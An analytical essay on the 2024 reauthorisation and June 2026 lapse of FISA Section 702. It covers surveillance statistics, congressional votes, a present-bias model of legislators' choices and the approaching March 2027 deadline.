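Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2012 and 2018, each time for at least five years. In December 2023 it used the annual defence bill to extend the law for four months, to April 2024. An amendment requiring a warrant for most searches for Americans' data then failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. Congress renewed the law without the amendment, and for only two years, as Marquis (2025) notes in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*.

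The 2024 renewal nonetheless added several limits. FBI staff must write down a reason for each search for an American's data and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve it. With narrow exceptions, they can no longer run a search solely to find evidence of an ordinary crime. The Justice Department must audit every search for an American's data within 180 days.

The same law also widened the power by letting the agencies gather intelligence on the international drug trade and send orders to more kinds of companies. According to ODNI, the court rejected the first certification on drugs in February 2025 because the rules for Americans' data weren't strict enough, and approved a revised one in April. An expiry date gives both supporters and critics of surveillance a chance to change the law.

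### Counting targets and searches

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes yearly counts of surveillance targets and of the search terms that agencies use to find Americans' communications. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms for Americans, FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
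| Search terms for Americans, other agencies | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

The number of targets rose by 30 percent in two years. FBI searches fell by 90 percent between 2023 and 2024, then rose by about a third, which ODNI calls a slight increase. Searches had been higher in 2022, at 119,383, according to a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). More than half of the fall since 2022 came before the 2024 law. The FBI had tightened its own rules in 2023, when Section 702 was also due to expire, so the approaching vote may have encouraged it to behave better, though the counts can't show whether the vote had that effect.

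These counts are also only a rough measure of intrusion. Each search term counts once, however often the FBI uses it, but one person may account for ten terms. If the FBI runs 50 searches as a batch and one is for an American, all 50 count. The FBI can search data from only about 3 percent of targets, those relevant to its own full national security investigations.

In 2025, about 3,900 of the FBI's 7,413 search terms related to people it was already investigating, some of whom might meet the standard for a warrant. Nearly 800 were mainly meant to protect the person named, for instance from a foreign hacker. Officials couldn't show probable cause against a victim, so a workable warrant rule would need to let them search with the victim's consent or in an emergency. Such a rule would still not protect foreigners, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points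 out.

The fact sheet puts the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9 percent. If that rate applied to all 7,413 searches, about 80 broke the rules. But Wyden (2026) told fellow senators that a secret court opinion of 17 March 2026 described "serious abuses" that affected Americans' rights. Outsiders can't tell whether he meant these searches. The 2024 law gave officials 180 days to review such opinions for release. They missed the deadline in September, as Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*.

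### How valuable the power is

The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). According to a fact sheet, Section 702 contributed to between 53 and 95 percent of the FBI's technical reporting on five subjects, including Russia, China and cyber attacks. These figures show how much officials use the power, but not how much they would have missed without it. If another source could have supplied the same information, the 60 percent figure would overstate what officials would lose without the power.

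The oversight board that found so little value in the phone records provided better evidence in July 2014, when it reported that Section 702 had revealed previously unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 of the cases it examined. The board still recommended tighter rules for searching Americans' data, and in 2023 a majority of its members wanted a court to approve the search terms. A legislator could therefore think the collection well worth having and still vote against renewing the law if it lacked a warrant rule.

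### The lapse of June 2026

In February 2026, Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* described the expiry as an opportunity for Congress to oversee the programme. Congress instead spent most of the spring on short extensions. In April, 20 Republicans joined nearly all the Democrats in the House to block an 18-month renewal that made no changes to the law, Roll Call reports. Congress then moved the deadline to 30 April, and later to 12 June. Wyden allowed the second extension only after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to ask for the release of the March court opinion, according to The Washington Times (2026).

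By early June, a bipartisan group reportedly had the votes for a three-year renewal with new safeguards. Raw Story's *Republicans had the votes to save a critical law*, which draws on Politico's reporting, says the group began to break up within hours when Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was the federal housing regulator and had no national security experience. The Washington Stand reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a strong supporter of Section 702, accused him of using government power against political opponents.

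The Senate voted on 5 June not to begin debate. On 11 June the House voted 198 to 218 on a three-week extension, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass. *House and Senate fail to pass short-term extension of FISA* reports that 19 Republicans voted no and seven Democrats voted yes. Three attempts in the Senate to pass a short extension by unanimous consent also failed. The law lapsed on 12 June, for the first time since 2008, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

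Collection continued because a provision in the law keeps existing court approvals in force until they run out. The court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that the agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service notes that the old orders still bind companies and protect them from being sued for obeying, though some lawmakers worried that companies would refuse to cooperate. The court had enforced such an order in 2008, after an earlier temporary law expired.

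### Why members voted no

If legislators had let Section 702 lapse because they gave full weight to distant harms to privacy, that would be evidence against a strong present bias. But the votes are poor evidence of that motive, because legislators had several other reasons to refuse renewal.

Pulte's appointment seems to have decided the June votes. The House extension needed 278 votes, so it would have failed even if all 19 Republican opponents had supported it. The Democratic vote had changed most. A fact sheet from House Intelligence Committee Democrats says that 147 House Democrats voted for the renewal in 2024 and seven for the three-week extension. These were different bills, but distrust of Pulte explains the change better than a new concern for the distant future does, because members who feared that he would misuse the power were worried about the next few months.

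The warrant dispute had more influence in April, before Pulte was chosen, and it kept some members opposed afterwards. Seven Republican senators voted no on 5 June (Silverio, 2026, *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying*). One of them, Mike Lee, argued that the government should need a warrant before it spies on Americans. In July, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and other leading Democrats said they would oppose renewal even under Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee for the permanent post. Privacy groups took the same position in Demand Progress' *Congress Must Enact Meaningful Section 702 Safeguards*. These objections don't depend on who runs the agencies, so they could reflect concern about later harm. But supporters of a warrant rule also point to abuses that have already happened.

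Present bias could help explain the lapse. Because collection would continue for nine months, members could rebuke the president immediately and postpone any loss of security until March. Suppose a member values the rebuke at 9 and expects a loss of 10 when collection stops. With a β of 0.8, she counts the later loss as 8 and votes no. If collection were to stop that evening, she would count the full 10 and vote yes. A patient member might also vote no if she expected Congress to restore the law in time.

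Supporters of renewal emphasised near-term threats. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), from the Republican leader's office, linked renewal to the football World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Himes said that if the programme stopped operating and a bomb exploded in Grand Central station three months later, he would have little doubt about the cause. However, the agencies were still collecting three months after the lapse.

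The president had also made a quick renewal harder. On 17 June he delayed Clayton's confirmation hearing, according to Roll Call's *Trump upends Senate path on surveillance authority* (2026). Fox News' *SEE IT* reports that he refused to sign any renewal unless Congress tied it to a bill requiring voters to prove their citizenship. Neither step concerned how Section 702 balanced security against privacy.

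### The autumn push and the March deadline

In the November elections, Democrats won both houses of the next Congress. Himes, who is in line to lead the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew Section 702 before the new members arrived. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports his warning that early in 2027 it would be "a very different 702". Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, also wanted a renewal in 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden thought he had never been so close to real reform.

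Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, proposed attaching the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. This can get a power renewed even if most members would reject it on its own. A member who values the defence bill at 20 and an unchanged Section 702 at −5 will vote for the combination, and one could infer almost nothing from her vote about how she weighs privacy against security. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a coalition of 27 groups asked congressional leaders not to use the defence bill in this way.

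The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA wrote to Congress in November that delay in restoring Section 702 of FISA would put lives at risk. As of 18 November, negotiators hadn't settled whether the defence bill would include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Congress still hadn't restored the law by 4 December.

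If Congress does nothing by 17 March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause. In 2025 it had such orders for an estimated 606 targets, compared with nearly 350,000 targets under Section 702. The Congressional Research Service reports that two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence, and to draft an executive order if necessary. Members could hold out for a warrant rule in June without stopping any collection, but they won't be able to in March, so an unchanged renewal may look much more attractive as the date approaches.
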